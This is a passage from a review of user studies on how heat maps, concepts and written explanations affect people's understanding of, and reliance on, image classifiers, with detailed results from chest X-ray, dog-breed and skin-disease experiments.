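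The researchers used Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and an artificial "oracle" map, which they drew by simple rules so that it pointed to the correct answer as clearly as a heat map could. Some groups saw maps only while learning, and others also saw them during the test. None of the six groups with maps differed significantly from the group without any. In the comparison of networks, people were right 67.8% of the time without maps and 75.6% of the time with the oracle map throughout.

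With about six people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect, and the numbers are unstable. For example, people who saw SmoothGrad's maps only while learning scored 80.0%, while those who also saw them in the test scored 48.9%.

The written answers are more informative. Of the people with the oracle map, 41.7% noticed that one network responded to cars or other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of those without maps. In the blurring task, the maps seem to have distracted people from a simple rule, which was that blurring never changed the network's answer if it had found no train or bus. Without maps, 83.3% of participants mentioned this rule, but with Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad only 12.5% did. One person with Grad-CAM maps instead proposed a theory about the vehicle's angle. The groups are too small for these percentages to be precise. Im and colleagues sensibly suggest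 that people who had maps for every picture concentrated on reading each map and stopped comparing pictures.

### Concepts without names

Comparing pictures may help users as much as an explanation does. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, point out that users discovered that Twitter's photo-cropping program favoured white people when they looked at its results. The researchers therefore tested whether explanations helped users more than a plain grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how confidently the classifier assigned them to one class or the other.

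The researchers generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. When the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks was also linked to the class. Because the researchers could change one attribute at a time, they knew that the classifier used mostly the legs, then colour, and shape to a lesser degree. The background and the animal's posture had no consistent effect.

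Each participant saw one kind of display and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers collected answers from 240 people and analysed those from 192, after excluding people who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers.

| Display | All five attributes | Legs | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
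| Pictures sorted by prediction | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Pictures altered step by step | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

The altered pictures showed the same animal changing gradually until the classifier's output changed. They made the legs and the colour easier to identify, but the background also changed slightly, and some people took this for a clue. Overall, the altered pictures' advantage over the sorted pictures was not significant.

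People who saw concepts did far worse than chance. More than half of them thought that the legs didn't matter, and four out of five thought that the background did. But the concepts had no names. They were recurring patterns that a program had found inside the network, and the display showed each one as a row of five pictures with a region highlighted. This display has the same problem as heat maps, because highlighting a block doesn't show whether its colour or its shape matters. One participant complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". The patterns were also only weakly related to the classifier's output, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.34. The result is therefore weak evidence about a label such as "red eye, 0.9", which names the property.

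The participants' reasoning also matters when explanations are in words. Many expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture, so when they saw a blue Stretchy, they concluded that colour was irrelevant and missed the bias. Participants who reasoned about what was "more likely" did better.

### Concepts that people can recognise

The most favourable result for concepts comes from *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021). It explains a classifier's answer with a "fault-line", the smallest set of features that would have to appear or disappear for the label to change. To change the label from goat to sheep, for example, the picture would have to gain wool and lose the beard and horns.

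Students without a background in computer vision studied 25 pictures with the classifier's answers and one kind of explanation. They then predicted its answers for eight new pictures without any explanation. Each group had 12 students. The paper calls their prediction score "justified trust".

| Explanation during learning | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 21.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 29.2% |
| LIME (highlights patches of the picture) | 46.1% |
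| TCAV (rates the influence of concepts) | 49.7% |
| Fault-lines | 69.1% |
| Fault-lines chosen to suit the user | 72.1% |

The order was similar for a second network, ResNet-50, with only four students per group. There TCAV scored 42.2% and Grad-CAM 21.6%.

These differences are large, and the students saw no explanations during the test, so they must have learned something. But with 12 people judging eight pictures each, there were only 96 answers per group. Akula and colleagues also removed poor concepts and fault-lines by hand because they had no automatic way to do it, and a real app couldn't do this for every photograph. Unlike a plain list of concepts, a fault-line contrasts two labels, and the gap between TCAV and fault-lines suggests that much of the benefit came from this contrast.

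Several of the Merlin users whom Kim and colleagues interviewed liked the mock-up list of concepts because birders identify birds the same way and teach others to do so. One said the list would let them check the app point by point and reject its identification if it cited red feathers that the bird didn't have. Others found concepts such as "long beak" too general and wanted birders' terms such as "rump" or "wingbars".

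Fourteen of the 20 users named as a favourite a different display, which drew boxes around parts of the bird and matched each with a typical example of that part. It was less successful when people couldn't tell what the match was about, and one user suggested adding a description in words. These are all opinions about mock-ups, and Kim and colleagues didn't test whether any display helped people predict the app's answers or correct its mistakes.

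Recent work on concept models has the same limit. Gong and colleagues showed 39 volunteers pictures with the predicted label and the most important concepts from their 2026 model. The volunteers rated from 1 to 5 whether the concepts were visible features, described the picture, and had a causal link to the label. The model scored higher than versions that selected concepts less carefully. These ratings measure plausibility and, to some extent, explanation correctness, but a volunteer who agrees that a puffin has a "yellow beak with colored tip" may not know how the model would classify a puffin whose beak is hidden.

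### How many concepts are too many?

Gong and colleagues write that fewer concepts make a model easier to interpret, but they measured only how the number of concepts affects accuracy. Accuracy was reasonable with 50 concepts and nearly stopped rising at 300. Because 300 scores are too many for a user to read in practice, their examples list only the top three concepts for each picture. This leaves out the rest of the calculation, including any concept that counted against the label.

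The best figures on how many features people can handle come from outside image classification. Alqaraawi and colleagues report that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others asked 1,250 lay people to estimate the output of a simple model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. People did better when the model had two features and its weights were visible than when it had eight features. The early classifier that Koh and colleagues built for birds has the same kind of final step, but with 112 attributes. If people already have difficulty with eight features, the full list is too long to use for predicting the classifier's output by hand.

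Similar limits apply to pictures. In trial runs, Alqaraawi and colleagues noticed that people who received too many examples looked at only some of them, so the team settled on 12. These limits don't translate into a fixed number of concepts, because a birder may take in "grebe-like head" at a glance, while the walker would need three separate labels.

### Why the same explanation helps in one study and fails in another

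The choice of heat-map method can't explain the differences. In the same study, with the same kind of participants, Grad-CAM gave the largest improvement of any method on huskies and wolves but the lowest score on the foxes.

Highlighting helps users identify a known, simple bias if the biased feature occupies its own region of the image, as the snow behind a wolf does. It failed for the colour of a Stretchy, which is just as simple but occupies the same region as the shape of the blocks. Researchers who demonstrate a heat map on a classifier with a background bias have therefore chosen one of the easiest cases.

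Unusual pictures make errors easier to catch for a related reason. When a network misclassifies an accordion as a breastplate, its heat map may highlight something odd, which warns the user that the label may be wrong. The slightly altered photographs in Nguyen and colleagues' study look normal, and a heat map that highlights the whole dog gives no such warning.

The effect of explanations is less clear when users can't do the task themselves. Lay people know little about plant families or dog breeds, yet heat maps helped them with the leaves and not with the dogs, probably because the questions differed. People only have to learn the classifier's rule to predict how it will sort a leaf, whether or not the rule is botanically sound. But they need to know what Gordon setters look like to decide whether a dog really is one. An explanation of the classifier can't supply this knowledge, although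 it may point to a feature worth looking up.

An explanation will also look more useful if the people without it had little to learn from. Sixt and colleagues gave their comparison group 50 well-arranged pictures, and it was hard to beat. In the study by Akula and colleagues, the group without explanations saw 25 pictures from a much wider range of classes and did badly.

### What about sentences?

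None of these experiments had people learn from written sentences and then predict an image classifier's answers without them. The fault-lines come closest, because the paper phrases the one about the goat as a sentence naming the beard and horns that are present and the wool that is missing. But the experiment compared different kinds of information, so it can't show whether a sentence works better than a list of the same features or a set of labelled picture patches. On this evidence, the claim that sentences help people understand an image classifier is an extrapolation from heat maps and concepts.

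The extrapolation has some basis. A phrase such as "short, rounded ears" names the features users should look for, which the heat maps of the foxes didn't do. A sentence can also mention a missing feature, which a heat map can't, and it can be limited to two or three points.

But this only works if the sentence describes how the classifier decides. If the sentences cite the red eye while the classifier relies on open water, the walker will probably expect it to recognise a grebe on a beach, and will be wrong. Someone who had seen only the photographs and labels might have noticed the water. People scored 32% on Peeky and Stretchy, which shows that an explanation can leave its users worse off than guessing.

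Sentences about single pictures also encourage the kind of reasoning that went wrong in that experiment. "Because it is blue" sounds like a rule, but being blue may make a label only slightly more likely, and only when the animal's legs are ambiguous. Users would need to know how often and under what conditions the colour matters, and a sentence written for one photograph rarely includes that information.

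A useful test would therefore include pictures for which the stated reason and the real one would lead to different outputs, such as the grebe on the beach. If all the test pictures show red-eyed grebes on water and dark-eyed birds on land, a person who has learned the wrong rule will get every answer right.

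## Do users trust explanations in words more than saliency maps, and with reason?

Doctors and medical students trusted a chest X-ray classifier more when its advice came with written explanations than when it came with saliency maps. They had little reason to, because the same classifier produced the advice in both cases and the written explanations did not make their diagnoses more accurate overall. When the advice was wrong, they did worse with written explanations than with maps.

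These results come from the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, who also tested showing a sentence and a saliency map together. That combination did well, but in a more recent experiment on dog breeds, adding sentences to saliency maps made people accept more wrong labels.

### One classifier presented as four

The 85 participants had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Most had studied or practised in the United Kingdom or Romania, and all had passed a screening test with three X-rays. Each judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. Every case came with some patient information and one finding suggested by the classifier, such as pneumonia. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

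Participants saw only the advice in one block, and in the others they also saw a Grad-CAM saliency map, a sentence, or both. The blocks came in random order, and the top-scoring fifth of participants earned double pay.

The researchers told participants several times that each block used a different AI model, but one network made all the predictions, and its advice was right 70% of the time in every block. If one "model" seemed more accurate than another, it was because of how its advice looked on the screen.

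### What people liked

At the end, participants ranked the four supposed models.

| Shown with the advice | Average rank | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| Sentence and saliency map | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
| Nothing | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| Saliency map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

Participants also rated sentences highest on all five qualities, including trust, transparency and how much they felt they had learned. On average, they wrongly thought the model with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with sentences.

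People outside medicine also respond well to written explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 online participants rated seven kinds of AI explanation, with and without a text by the multimodal model GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the seven was a heat map that marked a suspected fault on a circuit board in yellow. For this heat map, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.53 points on a scale from 1 to 5, the largest gain of the seven. Trust in the prediction rose by an average of 0.26 points across all seven.

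But the text about the circuit board also said that such heat maps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and faultless boards) from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. People who saw only the map didn't get this good reason to trust the system. Nobody had to find a fault or reject a wrong prediction, so the experiment can't show whether the extra trust was justified. Truss and colleagues themselves mention that a logical-sounding text may create an illusion of understanding.

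### Did the saliency maps deserve their low rank?

Clinicians have some reason to dislike heat maps. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers who interpret X-rays professionally disagreed with an AI system's heat maps 45.8% of the time and agreed with them perfectly only 22.2% of the time.

This doesn't explain why people preferred sentences in the chest X-ray study, though. The radiologists who rated the explanations for correctness generally scored the saliency maps higher than the sentences. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because a sentence can include the size, location and severity of a finding and so has more chances to be wrong. Still, nothing in the scores suggests that participants preferred sentences for being more correct.

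Clinicians also rate heat maps well when they have no written explanations to compare them with. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews studies, nearly three quarters of which used heat maps or similar methods. It describes a study in which 97 people from several medical specialties found Grad-CAM heat maps understandable and trustworthy.

The more rigorous studies in the review are less favourable. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% when they saw a classifier's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. Nearly a third of the changes they made in response to the explanations were wrong. High ratings can therefore overstate the value of heat maps as well as sentences.

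### When the advice was wrong

Kayser and colleagues found no significant difference in participants' accuracy between the four displays across all 80 X-rays. But when the advice was wrong, participants who saw sentences were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw saliency maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both.

Participants accepted 67.3% of the advice when it came with a sentence, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. A perfect user would have accepted 70%, so participants did not accept too much advice overall, but they accepted some of the wrong advice and rejected some of the right advice.

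The net effect again depends on how often the classifier is right. Suppose that overall accuracy was exactly equal with sentences and with maps. With advice that is right 70% of the time, a loss of 6.2 points on wrong advice then implies a gain of about 2.7 points on right advice. If people responded the same way to other classifiers, sentences would improve their overall accuracy by about 1.8 points when the classifier was right 90% of the time, and reduce it by about 1.8 points when it was right half the time. But even with the more accurate classifier, they would catch fewer of its mistakes with sentences, and catching those mistakes is a large part of why a doctor checks its advice.

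The evidence for over-reliance on sentences is stronger when they are compared with saliency maps than when they are compared with advice alone. Both of the main differences are between sentences and other explanations. The researchers report harm relative to advice alone only for cases in which wrong advice came with a relatively correct sentence. In those cases, participants were 10.1 points more likely to accept the advice than when they saw no explanation.

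Each participant also saw only six pieces of wrong advice per block. That gives about 510 decisions per display, all on the same 24 X-rays, so a few unusual X-rays could have influenced the result.

The researchers also made many comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance. When they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, some effects were no longer significant. The effect they report as still significant is the benefit of showing a sentence and a map together when the explanation's correctness matched that of the advice. Sentences plausibly cause over-reliance, but this study alone doesn't establish that they do.

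An experiment on a text task found a similar shift. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Participants received advice from GPT-4 that was right 80% of the time, shown either alone or with written reasoning, highlighted phrases, or both. The table combines the results for the two groups.

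| Shown with the advice | Wrong decisions after wrong advice | Wrong decisions after right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.8% | 17.0% |
| Highlighting | 72.4% | 15.0% |
| Written reasoning | 77.4% | 13.5% |
| Both | 77.9% | 12.1% |

Written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, but highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy. People who received no advice still made the wrong decision in about 53% of the cases where the advice was wrong, so the advice did not cause all of the errors that followed it.

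Other experiments found less harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations in words raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no measurable fall in how often people overrode wrong advice. But the result is uncertain enough to allow a fall of about eight percentage points, so the study doesn't rule out a harm as large as the one among the clinicians. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, neither textual nor visual explanations made people significantly better at following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

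### Correct explanations of wrong advice

When the classifier suggested a finding that wasn't there, the radiologists rated how correctly the explanation identified signs relevant to that finding. An explanation might accurately describe a shadow on the lung and still support the wrong diagnosis.

Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median correctness score and named the four possible combinations. The examples are from their study.

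| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice wrong** | *Revealing*: the classifier suggests collapsed lung tissue, and the poor explanation helps clinicians notice the error | *Misleading*: the classifier suggests bleeding in the lungs, and the good explanation draws clinicians into agreeing |
| **Advice right** | *Confusing*: the classifier recognises that the patient has inhaled foreign material, but the poor explanation puts clinicians off | *Convincing*: the classifier recognises pneumonia, and the good explanation supports it |

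The researchers call revealing and convincing cases "insightful", because the quality of the explanation is a useful guide to whether the advice is right. Misleading and confusing cases are "deceptive": a good explanation accompanies wrong advice, or a poor explanation accompanies right advice.

On insightful cases, the paper's statistical model estimates participants' accuracy at 76.5% with sentences alone. Based on the differences the paper reports, accuracy was about 77.3% with advice alone, 79.1% with saliency maps and 83.6% with both kinds of explanation. On deceptive cases, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with saliency maps and by 3.9 points with both, although the second drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

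Whether the explanation was correct mattered less for sentences than for maps. When the advice was right but the explanation poor, participants did 6.6 points better with a sentence than with a map, because the poor sentence discouraged them less from following the advice. When the advice is wrong, being less sensitive to a poor explanation is a disadvantage.

Participants' ratings of individual explanations fit this account. When they correctly rejected wrong advice, they rated less correct saliency maps as more useful. Their ratings of sentences showed no such pattern. A map that highlights an irrelevant part of the chest can reveal a mistake, but a poor sentence may still sound like something a radiologist would write.

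Participants also rated explanations as more useful when they agreed with the advice, and the difference was larger for sentences than for maps. The ratings don't show whether people liked a sentence because it confirmed what they already thought or agreed with the advice because the sentence persuaded them.

An X-ray can have a good map and a poor sentence, so the "insightful" cases for maps were not always the same X-rays as those for sentences. This makes comparisons within each group of cases imperfect. The statistical model adjusts for some X-rays being harder than others, but comparing all displays on identical cases would be better.

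The results also concern people's decisions, not their understanding of the classifier. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) makes this point about earlier studies that deliberately varied explanation correctness. Those studies measured how accurate people were with the AI's help, so a change in accuracy could reflect trust or reliance instead of better understanding.

### Showing a sentence and a map together

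On insightful cases, the combination improved on advice alone by 6.3 points, but across all cases it had no significant advantage. A hospital can't show explanations only in the insightful cases, because it would have to know beforehand whether the advice was right.

It might do better in ordinary use. Explanations of wrong advice usually contain less correct information than explanations of right advice, so their quality is often a useful clue to whether the advice is right. The researchers selected cases to cover the range of correctness scores as evenly as possible, so doctors may have seen more misleading and confusing explanations than they normally would.

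Making every explanation more correct would not necessarily help, because it would turn confusing cases into convincing ones but also revealing cases into misleading ones. With a very accurate classifier, the change would mostly be worthwhile, since wrong advice is rare. Explanations that became visibly worse whenever the classifier was wrong would be better for catching the remaining errors.

Explanations also slowed participants down. They needed an average of 36.0 seconds per X-ray with advice alone, 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with a sentence and 43.1 with both. Adding a map to the sentence therefore took almost no extra time. Showing both would add about 12 minutes per 100 X-rays compared with advice alone. Participants didn't spend significantly longer on incorrect explanations than on correct ones, so they probably didn't examine the incorrect ones closely.

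*Multimodal Explanations* (2018) had already argued for showing users both words and maps. Its system answered questions about pictures and, in a separate task, named the activity in a photograph. Which form explained an answer better could depend on the question. When asked whether a surfer was leaning forward, the system produced only the sentence that he was riding a wave, and the map conveyed his posture better. When the question was whether the sky was cloudy, the sentence was clearer than a few highlighted patches of blue.

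People then guessed whether the system had been right, which it was half the time.

| Explanation | Questions about pictures | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Sentence | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Sentence and map | 70.0% | 80.5% |

We can learn little from these figures about users who don't know the correct answer. Participants saw the correct answer but not the system's, which they could infer from the sentence. If the correct activity was mowing the lawn and the sentence mentioned a vacuum cleaner, the mistake was obvious. The sentences in the last two rows also came from different versions of the program, and the version with maps produced better ones. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the wording rather than the map.

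### When words made a map more misleading

Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, had people identify dog breeds with the help of an image classifier. The classifier's predictions came with either a Grad-CAM map alone or the map and a narrative written by GPT-4o. Every participant saw both displays, with right and wrong predictions.

The narratives made people more confident, especially when the classifier was right, but they did not improve overall accuracy. People were also more likely to accept wrong predictions when they saw a narrative. But the type of explanation made no significant difference to how often the clinicians called a finding "definitely" instead of "maybe" present.

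The two studies have compatible findings because they compared the combination of a sentence and a map with different alternatives. In the study of clinicians, the combination was the best display, and it led to less over-reliance than a sentence alone. Naiseh and colleagues found that the combination increased over-reliance, but they compared it with a map alone and had no display with only a sentence.

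The chest X-ray results also allow this second comparison. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with both a map and a sentence than with a sentence alone, and 6.2 points higher with a map alone than with a sentence alone. Adding a sentence to the map therefore raised accuracy by only about 1.1 points. The two studies differ on whether the added words do harm or make almost no difference, but neither found that they clearly help people reject wrong advice.

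Because the dog-breed study had no condition that showed only the prediction, it also can't establish whether people with maps and narratives relied on wrong predictions more than they would have with no explanation. If the maps made people more cautious and the narratives cancelled this effect, over-reliance might have been the same as with no explanation.

### Why the effect of the added words may differ

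The two studies' results may differ because their participants weren't equally able to check the explanations. The clinicians knew roughly what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. Most lay people can't tell similar dog breeds apart, and those in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues struggled to judge breed labels. They could confirm that a dog had pointed ears, but not that pointed ears ruled out the other likely breeds. However, the two studies differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of expertise.

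The sentences also came from different sources. The X-ray generator had learned from radiologists' reports, including the cautious phrases they use when unsure, while GPT-4o is a general-purpose model that writes fluent prose. A more assured style could make a wrong label more persuasive. But the radiologists' style didn't prevent over-reliance when the clinicians saw sentences alone, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

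Another possibility is that a map protects users only if it provides evidence that the sentence doesn't. In the chest X-ray study, Grad-CAM and the text generator used the same image features in different ways, so the map and the sentence could disagree. If the sentence describes the base of the left lung and the map highlights the right shoulder, the reader has a reason for doubt. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Morrison, Shin and others on visual decisions, in which people questioned the AI more when its visual and written explanations conflicted.

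Their own experiment is consistent with this idea. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning and also chose the phrases to highlight, so both probably contained the same mistakes. Adding the highlights to the reasoning did not reduce over-reliance, which was 77.4% without them and 77.9% with them. The task used text, not images, so this is only indirect support.

A narrative can even remove the conflict if its author sees the map first. In the circuit-board example from Truss and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol received the heat map and carefully explained what the yellow area meant, adding that the map showed where the model had found an anomaly but not why. A less careful language model could invent a sensible reason for an oddly placed highlight, as GPT-4o did when it explained the French fries beside the cheeseburger. The reader would then miss the sign that something was wrong.

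The kind of mistake probably matters too. A classifier usually confuses two dog breeds because they look alike, so a narrative for the wrong breed can mention several features that the dog has. Such narratives are misleading in the same way as those in the chest X-ray study, where correct explanations of wrong advice made clinicians more likely to accept the advice. If most of the classifier's errors were of this kind, the narratives would have increased over-reliance even if every statement about the dog was true.

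## How does the user's expertise change the effect?

In a large experiment on skin disease, written explanations made lay people follow a classifier more closely, whether it was right or wrong. Wrong advice barely lowered the accuracy of primary care physicians. Expertise may explain the difference, but the two groups did different tasks, and the physicians got few answers right to begin with, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

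Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title. The detailed figures below come from the 2025 preprint. Its participant numbers match those in the published abstract, as reproduced by Stanford University. Its main results for lay people match the rounded figures in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

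### Moles for lay people, rashes for physicians

Lay participants judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Beforehand, they had a short lesson on the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma: asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, a large diameter and change over time. For every participant, the classifier was right about ten photographs and wrong about two.

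The physicians had an average of six years' experience. They also saw 12 photographs, but they had to type up to three possible diagnoses into a text box that offered completions from a list of 445 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema). The advice was right in 9.5 of the 12 cases on average. Another 320 participants, all medical students, did the same task.

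One group saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence score. The other groups also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar photographs with the same label, or an explanation in words. GPT-4V, a multimodal model, wrote the explanations. It received the photograph and the classifier's label and had to give reasons for that label, whether or not the label was correct.

The order of decisions also varied. Some participants diagnosed each photograph alone before seeing the advice, while others saw the advice first and then reconsidered their answer without it.

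### Larger gains and larger losses for lay people

Lay people judged 69.7% of the photographs correctly on their own and 75.8% with advice. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with each aid.

| Aid | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
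| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Sentences | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Sentences had the largest effect in both directions. They come out ahead overall because the classifier was right five times as often as it was wrong. With ten right predictions and two wrong ones, the net gain is

$$\frac{10 \times 13.4 - 2 \times 21.1}{12} \approx 7.7$$

Wrong predictions lowered people's accuracy more than right predictions raised it, partly because people started with more right answers than wrong ones. If they would have been right about 70% of the time unaided, both on photographs the classifier got right and on those it got wrong, right predictions could correct only 30 answers in 100, while wrong predictions could spoil 70. On this assumption, people who saw the sentences accepted about 44% of the classifier's corrections and kept about 70% of their right answers when its prediction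 was wrong, compared with about 28% and 79% for people who saw only the prediction. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, the sentences raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance.

A less accurate classifier would change the balance. If *a* is the share of predictions that are right, and the effects in the table stay constant, sentences and the bare prediction do equally well when

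$$13.4a - 21.1(1-a) = 8.6a - 14.6(1-a)$$

This gives *a* = 6.5/11.3, or about 58%. Below that accuracy, sentences do worse than the prediction alone.

But at 58%, people would already do a little over one point worse with either aid than with no advice. Sentences start to improve on unaided judgement when the classifier is right about 61% of the time, and the bare prediction does so at about 63%. On these figures, the bare prediction is not the best of the three choices at any level of accuracy, so someone who cares only about the number of right answers should show either the sentences or nothing.

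The effects would probably change, because people who notice many mistakes may become more careful. The total also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but mistaking a nevus for a melanoma leads to an unnecessary doctor's visit, while the opposite mistake may leave a cancer untreated. Advice mostly helped lay people avoid false alarms, raising their accuracy by 11.1 points on nevi but only 0.5 points on melanomas, a gain that could easily be chance.

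There is reasonable evidence that sentences made lay people follow the classifier more, but not enough to give a precise break-even point. The change in accuracy differed between right and wrong advice by 34.5 points with sentences and by 23.2 points with the prediction alone, and the gap between these two figures was significant (p = 0.032). The difference between sentences and the prediction alone was not significant for right advice (p = 0.183) or wrong advice (p = 0.108) taken separately. If the random assignment split people evenly, only about 78 per aid gave an answer before they saw the advice, and each of them received wrong advice twice.

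### A wrong diagnosis that fits the checklist

In one of the misleading cases, the classifier labelled an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma. GPT-4V supported the label with the ABCDE rule, writing that one half of the mole did not match the other. This was weak evidence because harmless moles can also be uneven, but a lay reader could confirm the mismatch in the photograph.

Xu and colleagues say that the sentences rarely contained invented signs and more often cited criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. Such sentences can mislead users in the same way as correct explanations of wrong advice in the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues.

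The lesson beforehand may have made the explanations more misleading. Participants had just learned the ABCDE rule, and GPT-4V was prompted to follow the same rule and leave out any criterion without visual evidence. Its explanations applied the checklist for them and mentioned only the points that supported the label, which a heat map can't do. Part of the effect may come from this match between the lesson and the prompt, so lay people who had never heard of the rule might react less strongly.

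Lay people were also poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, lay people gained about 11 points more from sentences than from heat maps, and about 9 points more than from similar photographs. The sentences did no harm in these cases, but people who are persuaded by poor explanations have little protection when the advice is wrong.

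When the classifier was wrong, lay users' confidence also matched their accuracy less closely with natural-language explanations than with the other aids. They therefore could not rely on their doubt as a warning.

### Physicians with little to lose

On their own, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, which shows how hard it is to identify a skin disease from one photograph with no patient history. Advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The table gives the gain in points for each aid, both for the first diagnosis alone and for any of the three.

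| Aid | First diagnosis right | Any of three right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Grad-CAM | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Sentences | +17.7 | +36.9 |

The data don't establish that clinicians did best with only the prediction, which Zewe presents as a finding in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a report for MIT News. Physicians scored 8.1 points lower with sentences than with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (the preprint gives p = 0.268 in the text and 0.205 in a table), and plausible values range from a loss of about 21 points with sentences to a gain of about 4. When any of the three diagnoses counts, physicians with heat maps did better than those with only the prediction. Sentences had the lowest score on both measures, so they may well be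 the least useful aid for these physicians, but a larger study would have to confirm it.

Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by between 0 and 2.1 points, depending on the aid, and none of the changes was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own training and resisted the classifier's errors.

This conclusion is stronger than the data support. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points. About 19 physicians per aid answered first, and each received two or three pieces of wrong advice, which makes roughly 48 relevant decisions per aid. If the physicians were as accurate on these cases as on the rest, they started with a right answer in only five or six of them. The experiment therefore hardly tested whether a physician would give up a right diagnosis for a wrong one.

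It also could not detect when physicians switched from one wrong diagnosis to the classifier's wrong diagnosis. The same problem arises when users choose among 200 bird species. With 445 diseases on the list, it can miss much of the influence of wrong advice.

The physicians were also cautious about correct advice. With the classifier's help, about 33% of their first diagnoses were right, although the classifier was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians probably listed its diagnosis below their own, since about 60% had the right answer somewhere among their three diagnoses. So their resistance to wrong advice may reflect a general reluctance to follow the classifier rather than an ability to tell good advice from bad.

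Such reluctance would be more sensible outside the experiment, because the researchers chose photographs on which the classifier did well. On the full test set, the network used in the four main conditions had a balanced accuracy of only 48%.

Sentences did have one clear benefit for physicians. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with sentences, compared with 0.08 without any advice. When the classifier was wrong, confidence also matched accuracy better with sentences than with the other aids. A physician who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis can order a biopsy or refer the patient to a specialist. But a correlation doesn't show whether physicians were too confident overall. They could be 90% sure of their best answers and 70% sure of their worst, which could give a high correlation even if they were right much less often.

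### When the advice came first

Xu and colleagues also measured how many people were "deferential", meaning they were right only on photographs that the classifier got right. When people saw the advice before answering, this share was an average of 8.4 percentage points higher among lay people. It was 19 points higher among physicians who were shown sentences, the largest increase for any aid.

This may be a weak point in the physicians' resistance to error, as Columbia DBMI describes it, but the evidence is thin. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the increase for physicians shown explanations in sentences was 12.1 points and no longer significant (p = 0.150). Physicians shown only the prediction had no increase. The increases for lay people were not significant either, with p-values from 0.067 to 0.170. The order of decisions made almost no difference to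 final accuracy in either group.

The abstract of the paper's preprint says that advice shown first led to worse outcomes when the classifier was wrong. The published abstract says only that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The later wording fits the results better and leaves open whether asking users to decide first would reduce over-reliance.

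The definition of deference is also flawed, because it can count people as deferential even if they ignored the classifier. This matters most for the physicians. If the classifier was wrong on two or three of the 12 cases, a physician who ignored it completely and was right 11.5% of the time would get all of those cases wrong about three times in four, and would then count as deferential.

The flaw also affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with. Among lay people, the deferential group had an unaided accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest. But if everyone were equally skilled, with an accuracy of 70%, and ignored the classifier, those who happened to miss both photographs that the classifier got wrong would still count as deferential. Those two misses would also lower their unaided score, which alone would produce a gap of about 13 points. The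 people who need help most may be the easiest to mislead, as Xu and colleagues suggest, but this comparison can't show it.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

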